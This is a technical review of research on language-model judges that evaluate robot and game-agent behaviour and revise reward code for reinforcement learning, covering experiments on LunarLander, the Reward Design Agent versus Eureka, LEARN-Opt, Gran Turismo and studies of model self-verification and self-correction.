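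Combining both networks can work well even with imperfect labels. In a Minecraft task of finding and milking a cow, the judge's labels were right 78% of the time, and the trained agent succeeded in 95% of episodes. An agent trained on a detailed hand-written reward succeeded in 38%. These rates are somewhat inflated because they come from the best saved version of each agent, with three seeds and five episodes each.

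### Scores against comparisons

The best evidence against asking the judge for a score, instead of a verdict such as "A is better", is a single-author draft, *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026). Yu tested two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, on LunarLander, a simulation in which a craft must land gently between two flags. The judges read 2,046 descriptions of what a craft did from some moment until the end of its episode. These came from five stages of training and gave physical quantities, engine use and the outcome. The reference answer for each pair was the craft with the higher discounted return under the simulator's hand-written reward.

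| What the judge had to do | Flash-Lite | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Score each description from 0 to 10 | 57.1% | 55.3% |
| Rank a group of descriptions | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Compare two descriptions | 65.2% | 66.0% |

The first two rows cover 6,792 pairs and the last covers 823. A tie earns half a point, so a judge that always declared a tie would score 50%.

The stronger model was better at ranking and slightly worse at scoring. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs it scored were ties. When its scores differed, they put the pair in the right order about 61% of the time, by a rough calculation from these figures. Much of the disadvantage of scoring therefore comes from failing to separate trajectories. Ranking forced the model to separate them, and only 2.7% of its ranked pairs were ties.

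An accuracy of 66% is still poor, but this is partly due to the reference reward. Both judges' rankings were essentially perfect when one craft crashed and the other didn't. When one craft had come to rest and the other had run out of time, they agreed with the reward on only 62% to 66% of pairs. In 76% of those timeouts, the craft was standing motionless on both legs, but the simulator withheld the landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. The stated objective was for the craft to be at rest on the pad, with no mention of switching the engines off.

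Yu therefore argues that the figures understate the judges' accuracy, which seems fair, although the objective did include low fuel use. The same problem affects every accuracy figure that uses a hand-written reward as the right answer, including Tu and colleagues'. Somebody has to look at the pairs to tell whether a disagreement is the judge's mistake or reveals a condition missing from the stated objective.

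### Training on comparisons alone

Yu also trained agents on comparisons without fitting a reward. Eight attempts start from the same position. At chosen moments, the method compares every pair of attempts still running by what happened from then on. Each attempt's actions get credit equal to its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of opponents. For example, an attempt that beats five others, ties with one and loses to one gets (5 − 1) / 7 = 0.57.

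Most of these experiments used perfect labels computed from the simulator's reward, so they show how much performance is lost by using comparisons instead of numerical feedback, even when the judge makes no mistakes. On LunarLander there was no measurable loss, with an average return of 262 from comparisons and 252 from the same method with numerical returns. On HalfCheetah, a running task, comparisons scored 1,481, while PPO (a standard training algorithm) scored 4,488 with numerical rewards. Adding a critic raised the comparison score to 2,196. The critic is a second network that predicts each comparison from the two current states, so that actions get credit only for what the states don't explain.

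A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to the same comparisons did about as well as the critic on HalfCheetah, with 2,371. On LunarLander it reached only 205 and reproduced only about 70% of the comparisons. That share is easy to calculate before training anything, and a low value suggests that a sum of per-step rewards can't express the labels.

Not every step needs labels. Comparing all pairs of attempts at every tenth step used 10% of the labels, and without the critic the agents kept at least 99% of their performance on both tasks. Comparing each attempt with just one other, chosen at random, at every step used slightly more labels but cut performance on HalfCheetah to 81%.

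Comparisons don't record how much better one outcome is than another, which may matter a great deal to a designer. For example, a safe action might always earn 0, while a risky one earns 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The risky action averages −1.1 but wins 90% of comparisons, so training favours it. In Yu's test of a similar choice, all 20 runs settled on the worse action. Training could likewise favour a robot that usually pushes the package a little faster but occasionally crushes it.

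Monitoring a judge's accuracy can miss errors that the agent exploits. In one failed variant, Yu let a learned model supply the credit without the observed comparisons. The agent learned quickly for about 1.2 million steps and then got steadily worse, while the model's accuracy on pairs of states stayed at about 67%. The agent had found actions that the model overrated, and the accuracy test didn't cover errors of that kind.

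### A lander that had to keep left

Yu's last experiment used a real judge and required the craft to finish on the left half of the pad, a requirement missing from the simulator's reward. The true objective subtracted 80 points if the craft finished on the right without crashing. Flash-Lite received the requirement in plain English and ranked the attempts at every twentieth step. Each run cost about $5.

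Before training, Yu checked the judge on pairs of landings, one on the left and one on the right. It picked the left landing 98% of the time. In the training that followed, the agent crashed in every episode on all five seeds.

The check had covered the distinction Yu cared about, but an untrained lander almost never lands, so nearly all the early comparisons were between two crashes. The descriptions left out velocity and leg contact, so the model couldn't use them to tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact. Yu added both and ran five more seeds.

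| Training signal | Seeds | Landed | Crashed | Non-crash endings on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's reward (PPO) | 10 | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| True objective as a number (PPO) | 10 | 71% | 5% | 67% |
| Oracle comparisons, from the true objective | 10 | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Judge, first descriptions | 5 | 0% | 100% | none |
| Judge, with velocity and leg contact | 5 | 27% | 30% | 99% |

The second attempt taught the requirement in every seed, but it was much less successful at teaching the craft to land, and 43% of episodes ran out of time. Yu had decided in advance to expand the study only if at least 80% of episodes ended in a landing, so it stopped at five seeds. The landing rate varied widely between seeds, with a 95% margin of error of 32 percentage points either way.

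Yu attributes the gap to comparisons between similar failures. When two crashes differed by less than 5 points of return, the judge was right 53% of the time, and the new descriptions didn't help. For crashes at least 20 points apart, accuracy rose from 74% to 78%, a small gain compared with the fall in crashes from 100% to 30%. Velocity may have helped with a few kinds of comparison that matter a lot to training. An average over all crash pairs would hide that improvement.

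The stated objective may also explain some of the gap. The prompt told the judge that finishing on the right fails the requirement even if the landing is otherwise good. Under the true objective, a good landing on the right loses 80 points from a return that might be around 260, which is still far better than hovering on the left until time runs out. A judge that followed the prompt could reasonably rank the hovering higher. In some of the timeouts, the craft may also have been standing on the pad with its engines on, as in the earlier study. If so, more than 27% had in effect landed.

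### Which label errors do the most harm

A judge that is wrong 25% of the time can be nearly harmless or ruinous, depending on which pairs it gets wrong. Write a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1, and let q be the chance of an error. The average label is then

(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q.

If errors are equally likely for all pairs and q is 0.25, the signal from each comparison is halved on average. In 100 comparisons between a landing and a crash, 75 labels favour the landing and 25 favour the crash, a margin of 50 instead of 100. The individual labels vary as much as before, so the agent gets a weaker signal with no less noise.

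If errors fall mainly on near ties, q may be close to 0.5 for two almost identical landings and close to 0 for a landing against a crash. Labels for the two landings then cancel out, but that comparison would have added little to training anyway. Labels for clear comparisons remain almost as useful as error-free ones.

Yu tested this on LunarLander by corrupting about 25% of otherwise perfect labels. The average return was 262 with clean labels and 258 with errors concentrated near ties. With errors spread at random, it fell to 70 and varied widely between seeds. It only fell to 250 under position bias, where the simulated judge often favoured whichever attempt came first. The order was unrelated to the craft's actions, so this bias didn't push training in any particular direction.

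Random label errors don't always ruin training. With the critic, the return under random errors was 259, about the same as with clean labels. On Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm, the critic protected less against position bias, and one run in ten failed.

These results seem to conflict with the left-landing experiment, where Yu attributes the poor landing rate to errors near ties. The results probably differ because the left-landing experiment had fewer clear comparisons. In the corrupted-label test, about 75% of labels were still right, and the clear comparisons provided the useful signal. The real judge agreed with the true objective on 60% to 69% of pairs during training. Early on, almost every pair compared one crash with another, so a judge that fails on close pairs could provide little useful signal.

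The calculation also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on how far apart two trajectories are, and that it stays below one half. This assumption fails when the judge misreads the objective. A judge that counts hands near the package as hands on it may prefer a quick chest shove to a slower, careful push every time. For that pair, q is then 1 and the average label is −1. Asking the judge more often, or in both orders, gives the same wrong label.

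## Turning the judge's verdicts into revised reward code

A label that ranks the push above the throw doesn't show which line of code the generator should change. To refine the reward code, a system has to use the judge's verdicts to choose which candidate to keep, explain what went wrong and edit the code. Some systems also let the judge edit the criteria it judges by. A judge can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another.

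### What each use demands

Selecting a candidate is the least demanding use of the verdicts. Suppose the loop trains eight policies and keeps the best one. The judge can score all eight 0.2 too high, or misorder the worst six, without changing the choice. The loop picks the wrong policy only if the judge is mistaken about which is best. Such mistakes become more likely with more candidates, because the winner is often a policy that the judge overrated.

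A diagnosis has to be right about the particular behaviour. Suppose a robot shoves the package with its chest, and the judge correctly gives it a low score but attributes the score to slow walking. The score is still useful for selection, but the generator responds to the diagnosis by increasing the reward for walking speed. The diagnosis also has to concern something the simulator can measure, or the generator can't put it into code.

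Revising the code also requires deciding how large a change to make. A verdict of "too little hand contact" could justify raising a weight from 0.15 to 0.2 or to 2. The next training run tests the edit, so a poor guess may waste only time, provided the judge detects that the fault remains.

Revisions to the criteria are the hardest to check. A trajectory shows only what the robot did, so a judge that rewords the criteria is relying on its own reading of the stated objective to infer what the designer wanted.

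In *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models*, a vision-language model critiques a video of the robot's behaviour, and a separate language model uses the critique to revise the reward code. Because the language model relies on the critique for its account of the behaviour, it is unlikely to fix a fault that the critique leaves out.

*ReCoVLA* (2026) gives the model much less freedom. It starts with a trained robot policy that stays fixed. A vision-language model sorts the policy's failed attempts into categories, and an ordinary program assembles a reward for each category from ready-made terms. That reward is used in simulation to train a second policy, which corrects the first one's actions. The program also turns on the terms for later stages only once the robot has met their preconditions. A wrong verdict can make the system train on the wrong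 terms, but the model can't add a faulty term. This restriction also means the system can only fix faults that its existing terms can express.

### The Reward Design Agent, step by step

At the other extreme, Lee and colleagues let one model do everything except the training. Their system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), uses GPT-5 as follows:

1. GPT-5 receives the instruction, the environment code and an image of the scene, and splits the task into roughly five to ten subtasks.
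2. It writes four candidate reward functions for a tabletop task, or eight for a humanoid task. Each is a weighted sum of terms scaled between 0 and 1, including a large bonus for meeting the simulator's success condition.
3. The simulator trains a policy on each candidate and records three episodes per policy.
4. GPT-5 examines images from each episode, along with the reward code and the values of its terms at each step. For every subtask it describes the behaviour and gives a score of 0, ½ or 1.
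5. The system averages each candidate's scores over subtasks and episodes. It keeps the candidate with the highest average and a summary of its recurring faults.
6. GPT-5 decides whether to reword one of the subtasks. It can't add or remove any.
7. GPT-5 writes new versions of the best reward function, each with a change aimed at the main faults, and the loop returns to step 3.

After five rounds, a humanoid task has used 40 training runs, 120 judged episodes and 240 to 360 hours of GPU time.

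The average in step 5 can hide a serious fault. The package task has seven subtasks. A chest shove that gets ½ for hand placement and full marks for everything else averages 6.5/7, or 0.93. A careful two-handed push that stops slightly short of the mark also loses half a point, so it gets the same average. The judge's subtask scores show the difference, but selection uses only the average. The written diagnosis does include the difference, so the revision may still fix the fault.

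### Requiring both hands

The package case is the clearest published example of a verdict becoming code. The instruction in the main text is to walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal, with no mention of hands. A longer instruction in the supplement tells the humanoid to place both hands behind the box and make firm contact. GPT-5 turned this into subtask 3, "Place both hands on the rear face of the box, establishing firm contact."

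The judge was therefore enforcing a requirement that a person had written down. That is useful because the reward code had failed to enforce it, but it doesn't show that a judge can find requirements that a designer forgot to mention.

In the episode the supplement describes, the robot leaned its upper body on the box and pushed it almost to the target. GPT-5 gave ½ for subtask 3 and concluded that the rewards for moving the box had outweighed the reward for hand contact. GPT-5's seven scores average 0.64, although the episode never triggered the success flag.

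GPT-5 then made subtask 3 stricter. The new wording required both palms flat on the rear face and continuous contact while pushing. In the code, it added a number for contact by both hands,

b = min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact),

and multiplied the rewards for moving the box by b. Suppose the left hand scores 0.8 and the right hand 0.1. The average is 0.45, but b is only 0.1, so a reward of 0.3 for moving the box falls to 0.03. A robot that pushes with its torso while its hands are elsewhere now earns almost nothing for progress. This also makes exploration harder, since a robot that hasn't yet learned to place both hands gets little encouragement to move the box at all.

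However, the revised code calculates each hand's "contact" from its distance d, in metres, to the centre of the box's rear face, rather than measuring it. The simulator functions listed for GPT-5 provide hand positions and velocities, but no hand-contact sensor. The main factor in the calculation is exp(−5d), and a second factor, which checks that the hand is behind the box, is close to 1 in both examples below. A hand hovering 10 centimetres behind the centre scores about 0.6. A palm pressed against the face 30 centimetres to one side scores about 0.22, even though the box is 80 centimetres wide and this is a sensible place to push.

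There is therefore a realistic risk that the loop counts closeness as contact. The robot in this experiment may well have touched the box properly, but the reward would have been higher for hands held close to the right spot.

The judge also receives the same number. The prompt tells GPT-5 to describe the behaviour from the images and then classify success using the reward values. In the torso case, it cited hand-contact values of 0.14 and 0.25 as evidence of weak contact, which supported the correct verdict. If the hands had been hovering near the centre, the values would have been high and supported a wrong verdict. GPT-5 might still have noticed the gap in the images, but it receives only 20 per query, and a gap of a few centimetres is easy to miss.

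The package results also show why success alone is a poor guide to when to stop. The policy reached a 100% success rate within the first two rounds, but its alignment score (a model's rating of how well the behaviour follows the instruction) was only 0.30 at that point. It rose to 0.68 by the end.

### How RDA compares with Eureka

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four whole-body tasks for a simulated humanoid from HumanoidBench. They ran Eureka with GPT-5 and the same computing budget, but gave it only numerical feedback. The human-written rewards are the detailed ones supplied with the benchmarks.

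| | RDA | Eureka | Human-written rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| ManiSkill, success | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| HumanoidBench, alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| HumanoidBench, success | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

The paper reports inconsistent scores for the human-written rewards on HumanoidBench. The text gives 0.25 for alignment and 0.08 for success, while the main results figure gives 0.16 and 0.05. The table uses the figure's values because they match the averages of the per-task results.

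GPT-4.1 supplied the alignment scores by rating each video from 1 to 5. According to the supplement, Lee and colleagues divided the average rating by 5, but that could never give a score below 0.2, and several reported scores are close to zero. Subtracting 1 from the average and dividing by 4 would allow such scores. If they did this, RDA's 0.70 corresponds to an average rating of 3.8, slightly below "mostly correct".

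RDA's lead on ManiSkill comes from two tasks. It scored 1.00 for alignment on plugging in a charger, against Eureka's 0.33, and 1.00 on standing a peg upright, against 0.46. Eureka averaged slightly higher across the other ten tasks, at 0.96 against 0.94. Eureka also did better at inserting a peg from the side, with a success rate of 99% against 67%. With only three random seeds per task, one failed run can move a result by a third.

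Lee and colleagues' ablation gives more direct evidence that the judge helps. They started with Eureka and added RDA's parts one at a time on the package and charger tasks.

| System | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| With training continued from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| With the judge's analysis of trajectories | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Full RDA, with subtasks | 0.84 | 1.00 |

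The judge's analysis made by far the largest difference, and it raised success as well as alignment. The gain in success matters because the success flag doesn't depend on a model's judgement. But both tasks are among those where RDA beat Eureka by the most, so the gain on a typical task is probably smaller.

The benefit of splitting the task into subtasks is doubtful. Lee and colleagues credit it with raising success from 0.83 to 1.00, but in their results for individual tasks, the full system scored 0.67 on the charger and 1.00 on the package. The average is 0.84, which would be almost no improvement over 0.83.

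They also varied the number of candidates per round. With one candidate, the judge can diagnose faults but has little to choose between, and the system reached 0.46 for alignment and 0.20 for success. With eight, it reached 0.84 and 1.00. On these tasks, the system evidently needed several attempts at acting on a good diagnosis. Any reasonable selection rule would probably have produced some of the gain, because eight candidates mean eight times as many training runs.

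### One model in several roles

GPT-5 rewords the subtasks it judges by, so its scores are hard to compare across rounds. A score can rise because the behaviour improved or because the criteria became easier.

Suppose a video of an agent pushing a box with its chest scores ½ on "place both hands on the box" and full marks on the other six subtasks, for an average of 0.93. If GPT-5 rewords that subtask as "keep the upper body against the box", the same video would score 1.00, and the loop would record an improvement although the behaviour had not changed. Since RDA returns the best reward function from all its rounds, it might return one that scored highest only because the wording was more lenient. Rescoring the old videos with the new wording would reveal this, but RDA's published procedure does not include that step.

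Both rewordings that Lee and colleagues print made the criteria stricter. In the charger task, the robot held the plug in front of the socket and never pushed it in. The subtask required only alignment with the opening, so GPT-5 changed it to require gentle contact there. This was a sensible change, and a person might have taken a while to think of it. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the model loosens a criterion instead, and two examples are too few to tell.

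The final alignment score is more independent. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as the scorer to reduce bias between generator and evaluator. GPT-4.1 receives the instruction and the video, but not the reward code or the values of its terms, so a misleading "hand contact" number can't influence the score. GPT-5 wrote the reward code for both RDA and Eureka, so a general preference for GPT-5's work wouldn't explain RDA's lead.

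But only RDA chose its reward functions by having a model compare behaviour with the instruction, which is also how GPT-4.1 produces the final score. If the two OpenAI models misread an instruction in the same way, RDA will tend to select behaviour that fits the misreading and GPT-4.1 will give that behaviour a high score, an advantage Eureka doesn't have. Some of the 0.23 lead on HumanoidBench could come from this, but the alignment scores alone can't show how much.

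The simulator's success flag provides a separate check on GPT-4.1's ratings. In the basketball task, GPT-4.1 gave RDA an alignment score of 1.00, but RDA's success rate was 0.00. GPT-4.1 was supposed to give its top rating only to videos in which the robot achieved every goal. The flag might have been wrong, but since the reward for catching had suppressed throwing, GPT-4.1 more likely gave full marks to robots that never made a basket. Eureka scored 0.50 for alignment here and succeeded in 33% of episodes.

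Without basketball, RDA still leads Eureka on alignment, by 0.60 to 0.46. The lead shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14 and depends on only three tasks, one of which (opening a door) Eureka won.

Human ratings would help to settle this, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports any. The "human-coded" success rates in the supplement come from the simulator checking conditions that people wrote. Nobody outside the project compared the videos, whereas 20 people compared videos of Eureka's running humanoid. The experiments give good evidence that visual feedback can change behaviour in the intended direction, since the package robot stopped leaning on the box. But the claim that RDA follows instructions better across tasks rests mainly on GPT-4.1's verdicts.

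### Metrics written by a model

RDA still relies on a human-written success condition. GPT-5 can read it in the environment code, and the reward functions include a bonus for meeting it. Cardenoso and Caarls tried to remove this human input too. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a description of the robot and a one-sentence objective such as "Open the cabinet door".

A model writes the metric in two stages. A planner reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a way to measure it. A coder then writes one program to calculate the metric from the recorded states and another to rank the candidates. LEARN-Opt repeats this to produce three "analysers", which vote on the best candidate.

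The system creates the analysers once, after the first batch of training runs, and uses them unchanged in every later round. This prevents the criteria from becoming easier between rounds, but it also means a bad metric can't be corrected. The generator receives the best reward code and its metric values, but not RDA's written account of what the robot did wrong.

To see how much the invented metrics hurt the results, Cardenoso and Caarls ran the same system with metrics written by people. The table gives the average result of ten runs on random seeds that the search hadn't used. The last column gives results for the reward functions supplied with the simulator.

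| Task and measure | Model-written metrics | Human-written metrics | Simulator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 5.6 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Ant, forward speed | 5.30 | 7.01 | 7.04 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 4.46 | 4.53 | 5.79 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with the drawer open | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

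The invented metrics did considerably worse than human ones on the quadcopter and Ant tasks, and the results varied much more between runs. On Ant, the standard deviation was 2.50 with invented metrics and 0.41 with human ones. The other three tasks showed little clear difference. With either kind of metric, the average run did worse than the simulator's own reward on all five tasks.

Cardenoso and Caarls put more weight on the best of the ten runs, where the invented metrics did about as well as the human ones. The best Ant run reached a speed of 8.07 with invented metrics and 7.49 with human ones. But they used the human-written metrics to identify the best run. Someone without such metrics would need another method, such as asking the analysers to vote on the ten finalists, and the published comparison doesn't test how well that would work.

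In a separate test, Cardenoso and Caarls took 150 sets of results from earlier runs and checked whether the analysers picked the same candidate as the human-written metrics. Agreement improved with more analysers, up to about three, and fell when each analyser used more metrics. The extra metrics may have had little to do with the objective.

The tasks were also easy to measure. The instruction to "run forward as fast as possible" practically specifies the metric, which is forward speed. For the cabinet task, Cardenoso and Caarls told the model that a drawer is open when its position exceeds 0.35, the same threshold they used in their human-written metric. For the cartpole task, they told it that upright means an angle of zero. The model was therefore closer to copying a definition into code than to inventing one. They suggest that LEARN-Opt would be useful for ill-defined tasks, but these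 experiments don't test that.

### What a person added in Gran Turismo

Racing fairly is a much less well-defined task. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Michel Ma (not the Ma who led Eureka), Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked for an agent for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They assumed that nobody could supply a metric for this during the search.

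In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, a filter kept five, and the system trained an agent on each. GPT-4.1 then compared every pair of agents, and a Bradley-Terry model turned its ten choices into a ranking. One of the researchers watched only the top agent, instead of all five, and described its faults in writing. GPT-4o received these comments, marked as "ground truth", together with the agent's reward code and training record.

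To test the selection step, Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to label pairs of agents from ten of the rounds. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another (79%).

GPT-4.1 needed more than video to do this, although the people had watched only videos. Agreement was 71% when it had numerical records without images, and 63% when it had images alone. It also judged only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ended sooner, so it would have missed any bad driving later in the race.

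The written feedback mattered more. Ma and colleagues repeated the search with a model's description of the agent in place of the person's comments. They also ran a version with the person's comments but only one candidate per round, so the judge had nothing to select. An agent counted as valid if its collision time and time off the track stayed within limits based on GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, which trains on an expert-designed reward.

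| | Search with human comments | One candidate with human comments | Search with model descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid agents | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Finished higher than GT Sophy on average | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Without a person, the loop could still produce a very fast agent, but most agents broke the limits on collisions or leaving the track. Performance also tended to vary more between reward functions in later rounds. With human comments, even the version without a judge produced valid agents in eight of ten runs. On this task, then, selection by a model couldn't fully replace human comments.

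The comparison doesn't quite show that models can select but can't diagnose, because the prompt for the replacement feedback told the model not to judge whether behaviours were good or bad. The person could write that the agent hit too many cars and should brake earlier, while the model could only report that it had hit some cars. RDA's judge had no such restriction, and its diagnoses did improve behaviour. A fairer test would let the model criticise the agent as freely as the person did.

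The person may also have helped to set the balance between speed and safety. Ma and colleagues examined 200 reward functions from the runs with human comments, and every one contained terms for avoiding collisions and staying on the track. Almost all of them, including poor ones, could closely match the best reward function once an optimiser had adjusted their weights. The generator chose suitable terms but often gave them the wrong weights. The instruction doesn't specify how much contact is acceptable in a race, which is partly a matter of taste.

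Adjusting weights to match a good reward function wasn't always enough either. In one of two follow-up tests, the retrained agent finished higher but collided with other cars more often, even though its rewards correlated almost perfectly with those of the best function. Small differences in the reward can evidently produce quite different behaviour after training, so the agent still has to be retrained and its behaviour checked after each edit.

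Ma and colleagues also used the judge's verdicts to reject reward code before training, in much the same way as the ordering test. The filter scores a reward function by how often it agrees with the stored preferences:

σ = (2 × agreements − total) / total.

A function that agrees with 21 of 30 preferences gets (42 − 30) / 30 = 0.4, and one that guesses at random gets about 0. The filter needed about 100 preferences before it could predict which trained agents the judge would prefer. Each round added only ten, so the filter had at most 30 when it last ran. Ma and colleagues concede that it probably didn't help much. Even with enough data, it would only have predicted GPT-4.1's preferences, including any mistaken ones.

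## What the loop settles and what it assumes

Suppose the judge has complete information about the robot's behaviour, interprets the stated objective correctly and compares the two without error. It would expose many bad reward functions, but it would still approve some behaviour that the designer doesn't want.

### A perfect judge and a crushed package

The stated objective is still to push the package to the mark while keeping both hands on it. The designer also wants the package to arrive undamaged, but didn't write that down. The reward is again minus the distance to the mark, over ten steps from a start four metres away. A fourth robot joins the earlier three. It keeps both hands on the package and rams it forward a metre per step, crushing the side it pushes on. Its distances are 3, 2, 1 and then zeros, so its return is −6.

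| Behaviour | Return | Meets the stated objective | Acceptable to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful two-handed push | −14 | yes | yes |
| Chest shove | −14 | no | no |
| Throw | −10 | no | no |
| Two-handed ram | −6 | yes | no |

The judge rejects the throw even though it earns more than the careful push, and rejects the chest shove even though it earns the same. The main benefit of a sound judge is that the loop can detect when a high-reward policy isn't following the text. But the judge passes the ram, which meets every requirement in the sentence. The ram also has the highest return, and adding a term for hand contact to the reward code won't change that.

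A better judge wouldn't help. Suppose two designers write the same sentence, but one ships glassware and the other moves empty boxes against the clock. The judge receives the same text and trajectory from both, and nothing else in the loop distinguishes the two cases, so it gives both the same verdict on the ram, which is wrong for one of them.

A model might mark the ram down anyway. The prompt that Lee and colleagues give their judge asks it to check for unnatural or unintended behaviour, such as crawling, and a language model has learned from its training text that people usually want their packages intact. This check probably catches a fair number of common omissions from the objective. But the verdict is still a guess about what the designer wants, and the same check can count against a robot whose gait is odd but harmless. Adding "without damaging it" to the objective takes little effort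 and is much more reliable.

Lee and colleagues' simulator does not record whether the package is damaged. The environment code lists the package's position and velocity but not its condition, and the success condition requires only that the package be within 10 centimetres of the destination. The dimensions and density in the code make the package an 80-centimetre cube weighing about 2.6 kilograms. The judge would have to infer damage from how fast the robot hit it.

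### Is this just a model marking its own work?

The first argument against calling the loop circular is that the simulator gives the second model call evidence that the first one lacked. In Lee and colleagues' charger task, one reward function included a bonus of 10 for pushing the plug in, which looks large enough, but the robot never did it. The reward for getting close levelled off just in front of the socket, so the robot hovered there. This failure is hard to predict from the code but obvious in the video.

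Evidence from outside the model seems to help. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, found that models improved their answers with and without external sources, but that methods using external sources were more stable.

A judge that sees only the behaviour is also not checking its own earlier output. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, cites Tsui's (2025) finding that a model can correct an error when a user presents it, yet miss the same error in its own previous output. A new call that contains a trajectory and no reward code presents the fault as something the robot did. The judge's task may also be easier, because the generator has to anticipate every way a robot might collect reward, while the judge only has to notice that this robot is leaning on the box.

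The simulator records what happened, but not whether it was right. In a correction benchmark, by contrast, the external sources can contain the answer to the question. A simulator can record that each hand stayed 10 centimetres from the package, but whether this counts as "keeping both hands on it" depends on how the judge interprets the phrase.

The judge may not form that reading independently. In Lee and colleagues' system, the generator and the judge work from the same subtasks from GPT-5. The last subtask has to describe reaching the simulator's success condition. The judge is also given the reward code, so the argument that it sees only behaviour doesn't apply here.

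Whether the loop is circular therefore depends on the source of the fault. If the generator interpreted the objective correctly but weighted the reward terms badly, or if training got stuck, the judge can detect the problem from the trajectories, as with the robot that pushed with its torso. If the generator and judge misinterpret the objective in the same way, the evaluation is circular. A rising score from the judge is then good evidence that the code implements the model's interpretation of the objective, but no evidence that the interpretation is correct.

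### Is judging easier than generating?

The argument that a judge can catch what a generator couldn't avoid relies on a generation-verification gap, meaning that a model is better at checking answers than at producing them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives a formal definition. A model has a positive gap if a verifier that picks one of its n answers is right more often than the model is with a single answer:

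Acc_ver(n) > Acc_gen.

Even a small improvement satisfies this definition. If a single answer is right 30% of the time, a verifier that picks a right answer 31% of the time qualifies. The same work demonstrates a gap using a majority vote among the model's answers, which involves no checking.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three versions of the gap between producing an answer and recognising a good one. The gap can be computational, as with a Sudoku that is hard to solve but quick to check; factual, as when someone recognises a name they couldn't recall; or aesthetic, as when someone recognises good prose but can't write it. A robot's task can involve more than one of these. Checking that the package is on the mark takes a short calculation, while judging whether a racing driver showed good sportsmanship is closer to the aesthetic case.

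The broadest test of the gap comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They had 37 open-weight models solve problems from nine benchmarks and check solutions. Their measure is

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy,

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. It estimates how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer.

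Suppose 20 of 100 trained robot policies push the package properly. A judge that accepts 18 of those and 8 of the other 80 has a precision of 18/26, or 69%, a gain of 49 points over the 20% base rate. If the judge also counts hovering hands as contact, it might accept 40 of the 80 bad policies. Precision then falls to 18/58, or 31%, and the gain to 11 points, although the judge still accepts 90% of the good policies.

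Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when a model checked its own answers and the largest when it checked answers from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems didn't gain more from checking themselves, and were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. One likely reason is that newer reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves fewer errors for a separate check to catch. Qwen3 models checked their work in 96% of their outputs and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

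Gains were also larger for school mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions that depend on knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Gains were small for matrix multiplication too, because the models had no shortcut for checking a product. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and are no longer recent, so the exact pattern may not hold for a judge like GPT-5.

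Evidence from harder mathematics favours the judge. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to frontier problems, and people marked every step. The share of steps that a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both, so these models must have caught some real errors, at least on problems where most steps were right. (Where most steps are wrong, a model that rejected everything would also look good.)

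### Asking a model to correct itself

Finding an error is useful only if the next attempt is better. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without outside feedback. Newer models still have this problem on some tasks, though they gain much from self-correction on others. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to answer, then review and revise their answer, without telling them whether it was right. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after revision for two of the benchmarks. SAT asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

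| Model | SAT | BBEH, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 27.8 → 26.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 35.0 → 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 39.0 → 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 42.0 → 47.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 → 100 | 84.0 → 85.1 |

On SAT, a model can check its answer by substituting its values into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected many wrong answers there without changing any right ones to wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, it changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so the review left accuracy almost unchanged. Across BBEH's sub-tasks, average gains tended to be larger where answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65), and were negligible or negative for tasks such as recommending a film. This correlation is only indicative, because two other language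 models rated how checkable each sub-task was.

A review can also make results worse when no answer is clearly right. In Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, Haiku changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A refinement loop that always prompts for a revision could easily make good reward code worse in the same way.

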